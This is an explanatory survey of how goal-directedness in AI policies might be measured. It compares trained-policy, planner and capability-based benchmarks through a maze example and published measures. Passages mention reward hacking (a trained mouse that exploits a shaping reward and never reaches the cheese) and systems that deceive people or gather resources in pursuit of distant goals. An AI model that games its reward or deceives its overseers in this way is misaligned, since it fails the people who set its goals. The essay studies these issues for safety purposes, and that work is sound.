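# Can trained policies serve as the benchmark for ideal pursuit of a goal?

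## What it means to set a benchmark for pursuing a goal

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour aims at a goal. The term applies to animals, people and machines, such as a rat heading for food, a chess player trying to win, or a program looking for the shortest route. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to quantify goal-directedness. Each compares what a system does with a benchmark, which here means a description of what full pursuit of the goal would look like, not a test suite.

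Success does not measure how strongly a program pursues a goal, because it also depends on the opponent. Adam Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, a forum post on goal-directedness, gave an example from Go. It makes sense to describe AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol, as aiming to win, yet it would lose consistently to AlphaZero, a stronger successor. DeepMind's results indirectly support the assumption that AlphaGo would lose. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, report that after three days of training an intermediate program, AlphaGo Zero, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero then beat that three-day program by 60 games to 40. AlphaGo is the same program against either opponent, but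 if success measured pursuit, it would count as aiming to win against Lee and barely aiming to win against AlphaZero.

So competence, meaning how well a system succeeds, differs from how far it is trying. The two come apart in the other direction as well. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked language models to estimate the height of a block from noisy measurements, and then to build the tallest possible two-block tower, which requires the same estimates. Most models did reasonably well when the estimate was the whole task and much worse when it was one step in a larger one, often because they took too few measurements. They had an ability and did not fully use it. (These were models of early 2025, long since superseded, but the distinction does not depend on them.)

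Researchers want to measure goal-directedness partly for practical reasons. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that many worries about harm from AI concern systems that pursue goals, and that a measure would let companies and researchers track how strongly their systems do so. Everitt and colleagues add that developers could train for a higher score to get more autonomous agents, or monitor the score as a warning sign. A system that deceives people or gathers resources for a distant goal must first be pursuing that goal quite hard. A good deal of ethics also asks for only partial pursuit of a goal, such as making money without resorting to fraud.

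### One small maze

A mouse moves around a three-by-three grid whose middle cell is blocked, so the other eight cells form a ring. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner, and the cheese is halfway up the right-hand side. The mouse can reach the cheese in three moves along the bottom or five over the top. Each open cell is a state, and the actions are moves up, down, left and right. A move into a wall leaves the mouse where it is. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state, including states the mouse never visits.

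A reward function assigns numbers to states or actions. Suppose that arriving at the cheese earns 1 and ends the run, and that everything else earns 0. Later rewards usually count for less: a discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.9, takes a tenth off for each move of delay. In the notation of Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ from the starting state $s_0$ is

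$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over whatever chance there is in the maze or in the policy. The short route scores $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the long one $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward, so every optimal policy here sends the mouse right from the start.

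Reinforcement learning finds policies by trial and error, without a map. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) explains that its algorithms fall largely into two families. Value-based methods, one of the two, estimate how much reward will follow each action in each state. For the maze, these estimates fit in a table of 28 numbers, one for each of four moves in each of the seven cells without cheese, all starting at zero. After every move, the algorithm shifts the entry for that move part of the way, say half, towards the reward just received plus 0.9 times the highest entry for the next cell. When the mouse first reaches the cheese from the corner below it, the entry for that last move rises from 0 to 0.5. On the next run along the bottom, the entry for the move into the corner rises to 0.225, half of 0.9 times 0.5. With more runs, the positive values spread back towards the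 start. The policy is then to take the move with the highest entry, with an occasional random move during training so that the mouse keeps finding alternatives.

Go has far too many positions for a table. Policy-gradient methods work on the policy directly, typically with a neural network: a function with a great many adjustable parameters $\theta$ that takes in a state and gives out a probability for each action. The algorithm lets the network act, uses the rewards to estimate the direction in which a small change of parameters would raise expected total reward $J(\theta)$ fastest, and takes a step that way:

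$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\hat{\nabla}J(\theta)$$

with $\alpha$ setting the size of the step. In the maze, a run that ends at the cheese makes the moves in it more probable, and in the simplest version a three-move run does so more strongly than a five-move run. Nothing in the update mentions cheese. It strengthens whatever came before reward, which leaves open what the finished policy will do once someone moves the cheese.

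A planner uses a model of the environment, which tells it where each action leads. In the maze, it can reason backwards from the cheese. The two cells next to the cheese are worth 1, the cells before them 0.9, then 0.81, and the cell directly opposite 0.729. The best move is always to the most valuable neighbour, which leads towards the cheese. Other planners search forwards. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the A* algorithm, which first extends the routes with the smallest sum of length so far and estimated remaining distance. This gave the optimal policy on grids of up to 15 by 15 cells, as a benchmark for a language model's moves. Exact planning is impractical for problems much more complex than these. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* describes computing the optimal policy as "wildly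 intractable" when a system sees only part of its surroundings.

Training and planning also overlap. AlphaZero trains a network on games against itself, but it chooses moves with a tree search guided by that network, and it trains the network to match the search's results. Without the search, AlphaZero would follow a different, presumably weaker, policy.

### The goal and the reward function

The goal in the maze is a set of states with one member, the cell with the cheese. The reward function is a tool for training, and more than one will seem to fit. Without the discount, the short route and the long route both earn 1; the discount adds a preference for speed that isn't part of the goal. Or suppose that, to speed up learning, the trainer also gives a reward of 0.5 for every move that ends next to the cheese. A mouse can now walk to the bottom right corner and push against the wall forever,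 which is worth 5 after discounting, while stepping onto the cheese is worth 1. The optimal policy for this reward function never reaches the cheese, so a mouse that follows it would score well against the reward but fail at the goal.

That reward function was badly chosen, and a better one was available, but for some goals no suitable reward function exists. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats reward as a language for stating goals, in which the numbers are the syntax and get their meaning from preferences over behaviour. The paper restates a 2021 theorem by Abel and other colleagues about ordinary reward functions, which depend only on the current state and not on history. For some ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, no such function gives all the acceptable policies a higher value than all the unacceptable ones.

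Suppose the ring has no cheese, the mouse can move only clockwise or anticlockwise, and the goal is to keep circling in one direction, either one. For clockwise circling to outscore every policy that turns back in a single cell, clockwise must be strictly the better move in every cell (in an environment like this, a policy that no single change improves is optimal). By the same argument, anticlockwise must be strictly better in every cell. These can't both be true, so for a goal like this, "train the system on the goal" has no exact meaning until somebody picks a substitute goal or a reward function with memory.

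### Why prediction needs a benchmark

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a system such as the mouse has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps to predict its behaviour. We can therefore say that the mouse has a goal without finding a representation of the goal inside it.

MacDermott and colleagues turn this into a measure, using a simpler example of a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese on the left or the right with equal probability. Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese four times out of five. The hypothesis that it wants the cheese gives no probabilities until someone adds an account of how a cheese-wanting mouse behaves. If the account says that such a mouse always heads for the cheese, a wrong turn has probability zero, and the first one refutes the hypothesis. If the account allows one wrong turn in five, the prediction is as good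 as any could be. Shimi also accepts Dennett's stance, but he rejects the further step from "it has the goal" to "it will achieve the goal", because that step implicitly makes competence part of the account.

Any measure therefore needs a definition of full pursuit, a definition of no pursuit, and a way to calculate how far a system is from each. Existing measures differ on all three.

| Measure | Full pursuit | No pursuit | Distance |
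|---|---|---|---|
| Focus, from Shimi | Any policy that reinforcement learning on the goal can produce | No fixed point; the score falls as distance grows | Difference between the policies' actions |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness, from MacDermott and colleagues | The only optimal policy, or its exact opposite | Uniformly random actions | How much better the goal predicts the actions than chance does |
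| Capability-relative score, from Everitt and colleagues | The best return the system's own abilities allow | Uniformly random actions | Difference in expected total reward |
| Grid-world comparison, from Arghal and colleagues | The optimal policy | No fixed point | Share of optimal moves; divergence between action probabilities |

These choices change the numbers a good deal. The mouse in the corridor makes the right move 80% of the time, so a plain share of optimal moves gives it 0.8. Put random behaviour at zero and perfect behaviour at one, and it gets 0.6. On the measure of MacDermott and colleagues it scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69, or about 0.28 of the maximum. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets −1 on the reward-based scale, provided it was able to do better. On the predictive measure it gets full marks, since perfect avoidance is no more likely to be an accident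 than perfect pursuit. (MacDermott and colleagues note that one could attach a minus sign.)

Even a random benchmark needs a definition. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) draw a whole policy at random from the space of all policies, and such a policy can still consistently favor certain actions.

What counts as full pursuit determines whether a measure can separate trying from competence. Arghal and colleagues had a language model steer through mazes and found that its share of optimal moves fell steadily as the grids grew larger and more cluttered. Measured against an optimal policy, this decline counts as weaker pursuit, but the simpler explanation is that big mazes are hard, and Arghal and colleagues themselves note that capability confounds behavioural measures. Other errors look more like distraction than a lack of ability. When they put a useless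 key into a maze, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further, arguing that goal-directedness cannot be an objective quantity and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They observe that if the cheese is removed from the maze, every policy is optimal, so wandering at random becomes indistinguishable from looking for cheese. The predictive measure gives every mouse in that maze a score of zero, which is also the highest score possible there. They are right that a score means very little without its benchmark, but it does not follow that all benchmarks are equally good. Some rest on assumptions about how systems behave, and evidence can overturn those assumptions.

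### The candidates and what divides them

There are four candidate benchmarks for full pursuit of a goal. The first is the trained policy, which is whatever policy reinforcement learning produces when someone trains a system on the goal. The second is a planner, an algorithm that computes actions from a model of the environment. The third is the idealised optimiser, a theoretical agent that maximises expected utility with no limit on computation unless the theory sets one. The fourth is the capability ceiling, the best performance the system itself could reach by using all its abilities. By this last standard, AlphaGo could lose every game to AlphaZero and still count as fully pursuing the goal of winning, if it played as well as its abilities allowed.

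The choice of benchmark depends partly on three factual disputes about what training does. One concerns learned heuristics, which are rules of behaviour that training reinforced because they earned reward in the training situations. A mouse that has learned to follow the bottom wall behaves exactly like one that seeks cheese until the cheese is moved. If training mostly yields such heuristics, wall-following will count as full pursuit of cheese under a benchmark made of trained policies.

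Reward hacking, which means earning high reward without achieving the intended goal, raises a different problem. The mouse pushing against the wall has failed at its trainer's goal, but one can also read it as pursuing a different goal, reward, very successfully. What real trained policies can serve as a benchmark for depends partly on whether the second description fits them.

The remaining dispute is over how far incomplete optimisation leaves trained policies short of the best possible ones. If the gap is small, trained policies and planners will give similar scores, and the choice between them hardly matters. If it is large, trained policies set a low bar, which could be a defect or exactly what a measure of trying needs. Shimi wanted a low bar so that a poor player could still count as fully focused on winning. But in the comments under the post, he allowed that reinforcement learning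 might not be the appropriate way to set it.

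## The case for trained policies as the benchmark

In *Focus*, Shimi takes a policy (the system) and a set of states $G$ (the goal), and computes the system's focus on the goal in four steps:

1. Give a reward of 1 for every state in $G$ and 0 for every other state.
2. Collect every policy that reinforcement learning can produce with this reward. This set, $\mathrm{Pol}_G$, includes the policies a learner passes through on the way, so training that stops early contributes to it as well.
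3. Choose a distance between policies.
4. Make focus inversely proportional to the distance between the system and the set.

The natural reading of the last step is the distance to the nearest member:

$$\text{focus}(\pi,G)\propto\frac{1}{d(\pi,\mathrm{Pol}_G)},\qquad d(\pi,\mathrm{Pol}_G)=\min_{\pi'\in\mathrm{Pol}_G}d(\pi,\pi')$$

A literal inverse of the distance is infinite for any policy inside the set, because that distance is zero. When the distance is a fraction between 0 and 1, one minus the distance expresses the same idea, so the examples below use that.

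For deterministic policies, Shimi suggests the Hamming distance, which is the number of states in which two policies choose different actions. If the mouse's policy differs from the nearest trained one in two of its seven cells, the distance is 2, or 2/7 as a share, and focus is about 0.71. For policies that give probabilities, he suggests something built on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of action probabilities $p$ and $q$ in a single state:

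$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree, and it grows as $p$ puts more probability on actions that $q$ makes unlikely. A mouse that turns right 80% of the time has a divergence of about 0.04 from a trained mouse that turns right 90% of the time. If the trained mouse never turns left, the divergence is infinite, so a deterministic reference policy would need smoothing first. Shimi does not settle how to add up the divergences across states.

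One commenter objected that no distance between policies could track behaviour, because flipping the sign of one parameter can turn a capable neural network into a chaotic one. This is a problem for distances between networks' parameters, but Shimi replied that his distance compares what policies do in each state.

His reason for the whole construction is that a policy trained on this reward aims at the goal as fully as possible, by definition. (Others doubt that such a policy aims at the goal at all, since reward may only strengthen useful heuristics.)

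### What speaks for it

Focus can give a full score to an agent that tries to reach its goal but performs poorly. Suppose the mouse's first few successes all run over the top of the maze. Its table then has positive entries along the long route and none yet for moving right from the starting square, so for a while it takes five moves instead of three. This is a mistake by the standard of the optimal policy, but it doesn't lower the mouse's focus, because training on the cheese produced this policy. AlphaGo also keeps its full score, provided that training on winning produces something like its policy at some point.

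Using this benchmark also doesn't require knowing the optimal policy. Nobody knows the optimal policy for Go, so nobody could score AlphaGo against it. People can train policies, though, and inspect the results.

Much the same idea has worked in the neighbouring field of goal recognition, where a program observes part of an actor's behaviour and infers which of several candidate goals the actor is pursuing. In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022) trained one table of action values for each candidate goal, with a reward of 100 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, then picked the goal whose table was closest to the observed actions. They stopped every run after 500 episodes, whether or not the values had settled. Training for 10,000 or 30,000 episodes changed the length of the resulting plans by only about 5%, sometimes for the worse.

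These half-trained references did well. The tests covered block-stacking, the Towers of Hanoi and movement on a grid, with four candidate goals chosen to be close together. When the program was given every step, the version based on Kullback-Leibler divergence identified the right goal every time. When it was given only a tenth of the steps, its accuracy (which also gives credit for rejecting wrong goals) was between 0.90 and 0.95. An established recogniser that relies on a planner scored between 0.44 and 0.72. So a reference policy can be mediocre at reaching its goal and still provide plenty of information about what pursuing that goal looks like.

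But recognising a goal is easier than measuring how strongly a system pursues it. The recogniser only ranks the candidate goals and picks the nearest, however far away it is, so it would assign a goal even to a mouse wandering at random. The choice of distance, which Shimi left open, also matters. Amado and colleagues also tested trajectories with two wrong moves and the detour needed to recover. With half the steps visible in the block-stacking task, the accuracy of the Kullback-Leibler version fell from 1.00 to 0.62. A simpler measure, the sum of the learned values of the observed actions, still reached 0.95.

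### How much training counts

Shimi himself raised the most serious problem. With no lower limit on training, every policy belongs to $\mathrm{Pol}_G$, because any policy can be the starting point and training it for zero steps leaves it unchanged. In the maze, the untrained table is all zeros, so all moves tie and the mouse could do anything. Every system would then have full focus on every goal.

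Shimi suggested requiring that training update the value of every state, or of every action in every state, at least once. Joe Collman, who had given feedback on the idea, replied that this is too strict for some learners and too lax for others. A learner that must visit every position in Go will be extremely strong by the time it meets the requirement, which excludes the weak players Shimi wanted to include. If the learner uses a neural network, a single update changes its estimates for nearly all positions, so almost any training would meet the requirement.

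Rohin Shah, a researcher who had written a series of posts on goal-directed behaviour, raised a different objection, that the requirement penalises people for not knowing things they had no way to know. Suppose someone who wants to eat sweet things tries an unfamiliar fruit and finds it bitter. A policy that has updated on every state would already avoid the fruit, so the person scores lower on focus for trying it. Shimi called the example spot on, though he pointed out that the person would still score well if such mistakes were rare. He later said that he no longer believed in the requirement and had no decent alternative.

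Even a limit on training would not be enough, because the set of "all policies that reinforcement learning can produce" depends on what counts as reinforcement learning. Shah imagined an algorithm that outputs one fixed policy if the goal is $G$ and trains normally for any other goal. Nobody would write this algorithm, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes it, and if enough algorithms like it are allowed, the set again includes every policy.

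The obvious remedy is to name one respectable algorithm. Shimi had mentioned SARSA, a value-based method similar to the one that trained the mouse, except that it updates towards the value of the action the learner actually takes next rather than the best one available. Shah replied that SARSA with a table does not generalise at all. Each update changes only one cell's entry, so the policy learns nothing about cells it has not visited. He regards generalisation as a key feature of goal-directedness, and a benchmark that lacks it is a strange standard for full pursuit.

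Shimi answered that the set could include model-based methods, which learn how the environment responds and can therefore work out what to do in unfamiliar states. He had explored that connection in an earlier post, *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, which starts from a distinction in psychology between habits and behaviour guided by knowledge of consequences. Shah commented there that methods without a model can look goal-directed too, for example AlphaZero with its search switched off. Under the later post, Shah noted that approximating the values with a function, even a simple linear one, gives some generalisation, but that reinforcement-learning policies in 2020 were still typically terrible at it.

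The benchmark therefore fails if the set of algorithms is broad, because it admits every policy, and also if the set is narrow, because it excludes behaviour that plainly aims at the goal. This problem prompted Shimi's concession about reinforcement learning, though he maintained that some way of computing focus exists. Tan Zhi-Xuan, another commenter, was already working on an alternative that replaces training with search using limited computation.

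John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the set of policies was more interesting than the score. He suggested studying the attractors of training, the policies on which training settles. One could ask, for instance, for which algorithms and goals the attractors obey Dutch book theorems, which show that an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose. Shimi agreed that the disputes over resources and algorithms came down to finding attractors that are neither trivial nor too restrictive. Using attractors would avoid the zero-training problem, because training does not settle at an arbitrary starting point, and would also exclude half-trained policies. A weak player could then qualify only if some limited learner, such as a very small network, had trained until it stopped improving and still played that badly.

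### Telling one goal from another

Michele Campolo, who commented on the idea before publication, gave an example in which focus barely distinguishes two goals. There are $N$ states in a row, $s_1$ to $s_N$. In each state, one action moves the agent a step forward and the other returns it to $s_1$. One agent trains with a reward only at $s_k$, and another trains with a reward only at $s_{k+1}$.

With discounting, the $s_k$ agent learns to move forward until it reaches $s_k$ and then to go back to the start. That brings it to $s_k$ again in $k$ moves, whereas taking one more step forward first would cost $k+1$. If it ever finds itself beyond $s_k$, it goes back as well. The $s_{k+1}$ agent follows the same pattern one state further along. The two policies therefore agree in every state except $s_k$, where one turns back and the other carries on:

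$$d(\pi_k,\pi_{k+1})=\frac{1}{N}\longrightarrow 0\quad\text{as } N\to\infty$$

In a chain of ten states, the $s_k$ agent has a focus of 0.9 on the other agent's goal, and in a chain of a thousand it has 0.999. Yet if it starts at $s_1$ it never reaches $s_{k+1}$, however long it runs. (This assumes a sensible lower limit on training. Without one, its policy is already in the other agent's set and the distance is zero.)

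Campolo allowed that this might be harmless and mean only that the two goals are similar. Shimi took it as a case of two distinct goals with almost maximal focus, and suggested that behaviour may not tell them apart. That seems too pessimistic, since anyone watching the two agents can see where they turn round. The problem comes from giving every state equal weight, including the many that neither agent visits. If each state is weighted by the time an agent spends in it, the $s_k$ agent makes the wrong move once in every $k$ steps, regardless of $N$. That is half the time for $k=2$, but for $k=1000$ the score is still almost perfect, so the reweighting helps only when the goal is close. Both weightings still rank the goals correctly, which fits the success of goal recognition.

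Collman objected that a system that only ever fetches bananas would have maximal focus on an "or" goal such as "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess". He proposed redefining a goal as a function that picks out a set of states in each of many environments, and scoring the system by its distance from the trained policies in the environment where that distance is largest. The environments would then include a place with no bananas and a chessboard with mate in one.

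Shimi liked the idea but did not see how it solved the problem. He held that focus on a larger goal is always at least as high as focus on a smaller goal contained in it, and he preferred to discount each score by the triviality of the goal. The goal that contains every possible state is the extreme case, since every policy achieves it. But Collman's own test case seems to break that rule. In a place with a chessboard but no bananas, any policy will pass as a banana-seeker, just as any policy passes as a cheese-seeker in the maze without cheese. Training on "bananas or chess" there soon finds the checkmate, so a system that ignores the board is some distance from the trained policies. The banana-fetcher therefore keeps its full focus on bananas but loses some on the larger goal. Because the measure uses the largest distance, a single environment in which the system is incompetent can ruin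 the whole score, which makes the score depend on competence again.

### Shimi's second attempt

In 2021 Shimi returned to the problem with *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, which redefines a goal as a function from environments to sets of states, as Collman had proposed. The goal must also be simpler than the system, meaning that a shorter program can specify it. This rules out defining the goal as "wherever the system ends up".

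Focus is now measured with four numbers. The first is the complexity of the goal. Generalisation is how often the system reaches the goal across environments and starting points, corrected for goals that random movement would reach anyway. Efficiency is the number of steps an optimal policy needs divided by the number the system takes. Explainability is how well the goal accounts for the system's individual actions, and it is the only measure that still uses the trained policy. Shimi saw no reason to require an optimal policy here, because a decent one that moves towards the goal explains behaviour just as well.

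Shimi also replaced the lower limit on training with a limit on performance. The reference policy can come from any stage of training, but it must earn a set multiple of the reward that random behaviour earns. This rules out the aimless starting policy, but the multiple is a free parameter, and Shimi admitted that he had no idea how to choose it.

To compute explainability, he takes the learned values $q_\mu$ of the reference policy $\mu$ and averages, over the steps of a run, how far the system's action $a_t$ falls short of the best-valued one:

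$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{\max_a q_\mu(s_t,a)-q_\mu(s_t,a_t)}{\max_a q_\mu(s_t,a)}$$

Wentworth pointed out that adding a constant to all the values changes the relative shortfall but not the preferences the values represent. If the best action is worth 0.9 and the system's action 0.81, the shortfall is 0.1 as a fraction of the best action's value. Adding 9 to both values reduces that fraction to about 0.009, although neither the goal nor the behaviour has changed.

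He also complained more broadly that when several conflicting formulas all seem to capture an intuition, nobody has understood the intuition well enough to quantify it, and each formula is only a proxy. "Sufficient statistics" would have to summarise everything about a system that is relevant to its goal-directedness, and Shimi had not argued that his did. After a private conversation, Shimi agreed and went back to look for constraints that only one formula could satisfy.

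### Random rewards in place of a named goal

Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* starts with optimal policies and switches to trained ones for convenience. In the paper, a policy is goal-directed if it looks like the kind of policy that would be nearly optimal for some reward function, preferably a sparse one, with reward in only a few places. This definition does not depend on any particular goal.

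To make "looks like" precise, Xu and Rivera compare ways of drawing a policy at random. Uniform policy sampling (UPS) picks an action for each state by chance. Uniform reward sampling (URS) draws a random reward function and then takes a policy that is nearly optimal for it. Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) does the same with reward functions that are close to zero almost everywhere. The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi_0$ is a ratio of two of these probabilities, for example

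$$G(\pi_0)=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid \mathrm{URS})}{P(\pi_0\mid \mathrm{UPS})}$$

Neither direct calculation nor brute force will give the numerator, because there are far too many reward functions. Instead, they mix equal numbers of policies from the two sources and train a classifier to guess where each came from. If $p$ is the probability it gives to URS, Bayes' rule says that $p=P(\pi_0|\mathrm{URS})/\big(P(\pi_0|\mathrm{URS})+P(\pi_0|\mathrm{UPS})\big)$, and rearranging gives

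$$G(\pi_0)=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A policy that the classifier assigns to URS with 80% confidence scores 4, and one it can't place scores 1.

Xu and Rivera could compute optimal policies exactly in small random environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful feature for the classifier was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Optimal policies did so less than random ones, and they passed through states with more ways out. In environments with no such structure, where any action could lead to any state, the optimal policies for 10,000 random reward functions were almost all different, and there was very little for a classifier to learn. Their classifiers also could not separate sparse from dense rewards in the small environments.

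They then moved to Taxi, a standard task in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, and replaced near-optimal policies with trained ones. They trained 50 value tables on sparse random rewards and 50 on dense ones, for 10,000 episodes each, and their classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. An earlier write-up of this line of work, *measuring coherence and goal directedness in rl policies*, gives two assumptions behind the substitution. Training must have come close to the optimum for each reward function, and it must yield a fair sample of the near-optimal policies, because a classifier could otherwise pick up patterns caused by the training algorithm instead of the reward. Xu and Rivera tried to guard against this by mixing in policies produced with tree search. They did not compare the trained policies with optimal ones, which they describe as intractable to find here,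 although Taxi has just 500 states and six actions, few enough for an ordinary computer to solve it exactly.

The checks on Taxi went badly. Xu and Rivera took competent taxi policies and changed 70 to 80 actions in each so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the ratings hardly moved. They then swapped the actions in pairs, which in Taxi reverses every direction of travel, and the ratings still did not change. The classifiers seem to have measured how often a policy stays put. The two write-ups even disagree about ordinary Taxi agents. The earlier classifier placed them with the sparse-reward policies until they had trained for about 10,000 episodes, after which the rating declined. The later one placed them with the dense-reward policies however long they trained. (The definition of sparse rewards changed somewhat in between.)

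Xu and Rivera stretched the analogy further in an experiment on Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies of the model on maths problems, computing the training error on all the words of a text or on one or ten chosen at random. A classifier that used the models' internal activations correctly ranked new copies, trained on a different set of maths problems, by how many words were used to compute the error. This shows that a classifier can detect this difference in training, but it shows little about goals unless computing the error on fewer words makes a model more goal-directed, which nobody has established.

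Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such classifiers can find goals inside a system, since very different internals can produce the same pursuit. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier given the raw weights could not identify which task a network had learned. Raw weights are a much harder input than actions, so the result counts against looking for goals in the weights but not against comparing behaviour. Xu and Rivera acknowledge the deeper difficulty that a classifier may merely learn to recognise policies trained in a certain way. Calling its output goal-directedness would then assume that such training makes policies goal-directed, which is what they had set out to test.

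The two measures also differ in purpose. Xu and Rivera use a trained policy to stand in for a nearly optimal one, so poor training is an error in their benchmark, whereas poorly trained policies are Shimi's reason for using the benchmark.

### Trained references in 2025 and 2026

Recent measures of goal-directedness, such as those of Everitt and colleagues and Arghal and colleagues, mostly don't use trained policies as references, but researchers still use them in goal recognition. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) extends the approach of Amado and colleagues to continuous spaces, such as the movements of a robot arm. It trains a policy for each goal, measures the distance from that policy to the observed actions, and converts the distances into probabilities, so that the goal with the closest policy is the most likely.

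A single trained reference can fail when an actor habitually prefers one of several equally good routes. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, describe a person who can walk to the grocery by two equally short routes and always takes the one through the park. They built a grid version with two goals, one to the north-east and one to the south-east. The actor went north first to reach the northern goal and east first to reach the southern one, but the reference policy for the northern goal had mostly learned to go east first. Given the first 20 to 40% of each path, the recogniser with trained references scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is no better than guessing. Recognisers trained to imitate examples of the actor's own paths scored 1. When the actor took shortest paths without such a habit, there were two or four candidate goals, and the recognisers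 saw only a tenth of each path, the trained references did slightly better than direct imitation.

Shimi's definition of focus can handle the park example. $\mathrm{Pol}_G$ contains every policy that training can produce, and a learner with different early luck would have settled on the northern route, so the walker is close to some member of the set. The failure comes from using one trained policy to represent the whole set. Computing focus therefore requires training many policies for each goal, varied enough to cover the reasonable routes but not so varied that any route would qualify.

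Imitating an agent's behavior avoids that work, but the resulting policy can't serve as the benchmark. If a mouse goes for the cheese half the time, a policy copied from it would do the same, and using that policy as the benchmark would count going for the cheese half the time as full pursuit.

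## The case for planners as the benchmark

Using a planner avoids most of the choices that made focus hard to define. A planner calculates good moves from a model of the environment, so nobody has to decide which learning algorithm to use or when to stop training. Anyone who runs the same planner on the same maze also gets the same benchmark. Researchers have built benchmarks from planners that never make mistakes, stop searching early, or make random errors.

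### Scoring a language model against A*

The A* algorithm, which Arghal and colleagues used to find optimal moves, extends partial routes in order of estimated total length,

$$f(s)=c(s)+h(s)$$

where $c(s)$ is the number of moves taken to reach cell $s$, and the search heuristic $h(s)$ is a quick guess at the number still to come. (A search heuristic is part of a planner and has nothing to do with learned heuristics.) On a grid, the guess is usually the Manhattan distance, which counts the rows and columns between the cell and the goal and ignores walls.

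In the mouse's ring-shaped maze, the cell to the right of the start and the cell above it both have $f=1+2=3$. One step further, the corner below the cheese has $f=2+1=3$ and the top left corner has $f=2+3=5$. A* therefore stops exploring the upper route and reaches the cheese along the bottom. Walls can only make a route longer, so the guess is never too high, which guarantees that A* finds a shortest route.

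Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They gave it the whole grid as text and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model chose one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 cells on a side, with six wall densities ranging from an open floor to a maze with no loops. The test used ten random grids of each kind, with ten runs on each grid, and a run ended after one and a half times as many moves as the shortest route required.

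They scored the model in two ways. Per-action accuracy is the share of moves that are optimal. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the model's action probabilities $p$ with those of an optimal policy $q$ that chooses evenly among equally good moves:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

Because it compares each policy with their average $m$, it stays finite even when the model makes a move that the planner never makes.

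Accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in the densest mazes. The divergence rose as accuracy fell. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the errors depended on the difficulty of the task rather than on incidental features of the layout.

The experiments with keys are harder to interpret. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and reached the goal in every run. It also made detours to pick up a useless key in 17% of runs, possibly because keys in its training data usually mean progress in a game. In another test, where two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Its accuracy was slightly higher than in the same maze without a key (76.0% against 74.3%), but it reached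 the goal a little less often.

Per-action accuracy can't detect a preference between two optimal routes. The divergence penalizes that preference even though it isn't an error. An agent that always takes the same one of two equally good moves gets full marks for accuracy, but its divergence in that cell is 0.22, nearly a third of the maximum of 0.69.

### Optimal on whose map?

A model can make a wrong move because it misrepresents the maze. To look for such cases, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts what is in each cell from the model's internal activations. The probe was right for about 70% of cells and placed the model and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls. They then calculated the optimal moves on this decoded map and compared the model's moves with them.

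| Side of grid | Moves optimal in the real maze | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been correct if the decoded map were accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an imprecise internal map rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

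The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. At every size, the real maze explains the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map. On a fairly open grid, two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal, so even an unrelated map would make many wrong moves look right. Arghal and colleagues reply that they had reduced a blurred position to a single cell, and that the decoded maps do better than the real maze when several candidate positions are considered. But if a move is counted as right when it suits any candidate, adding candidates can only raise the figure.

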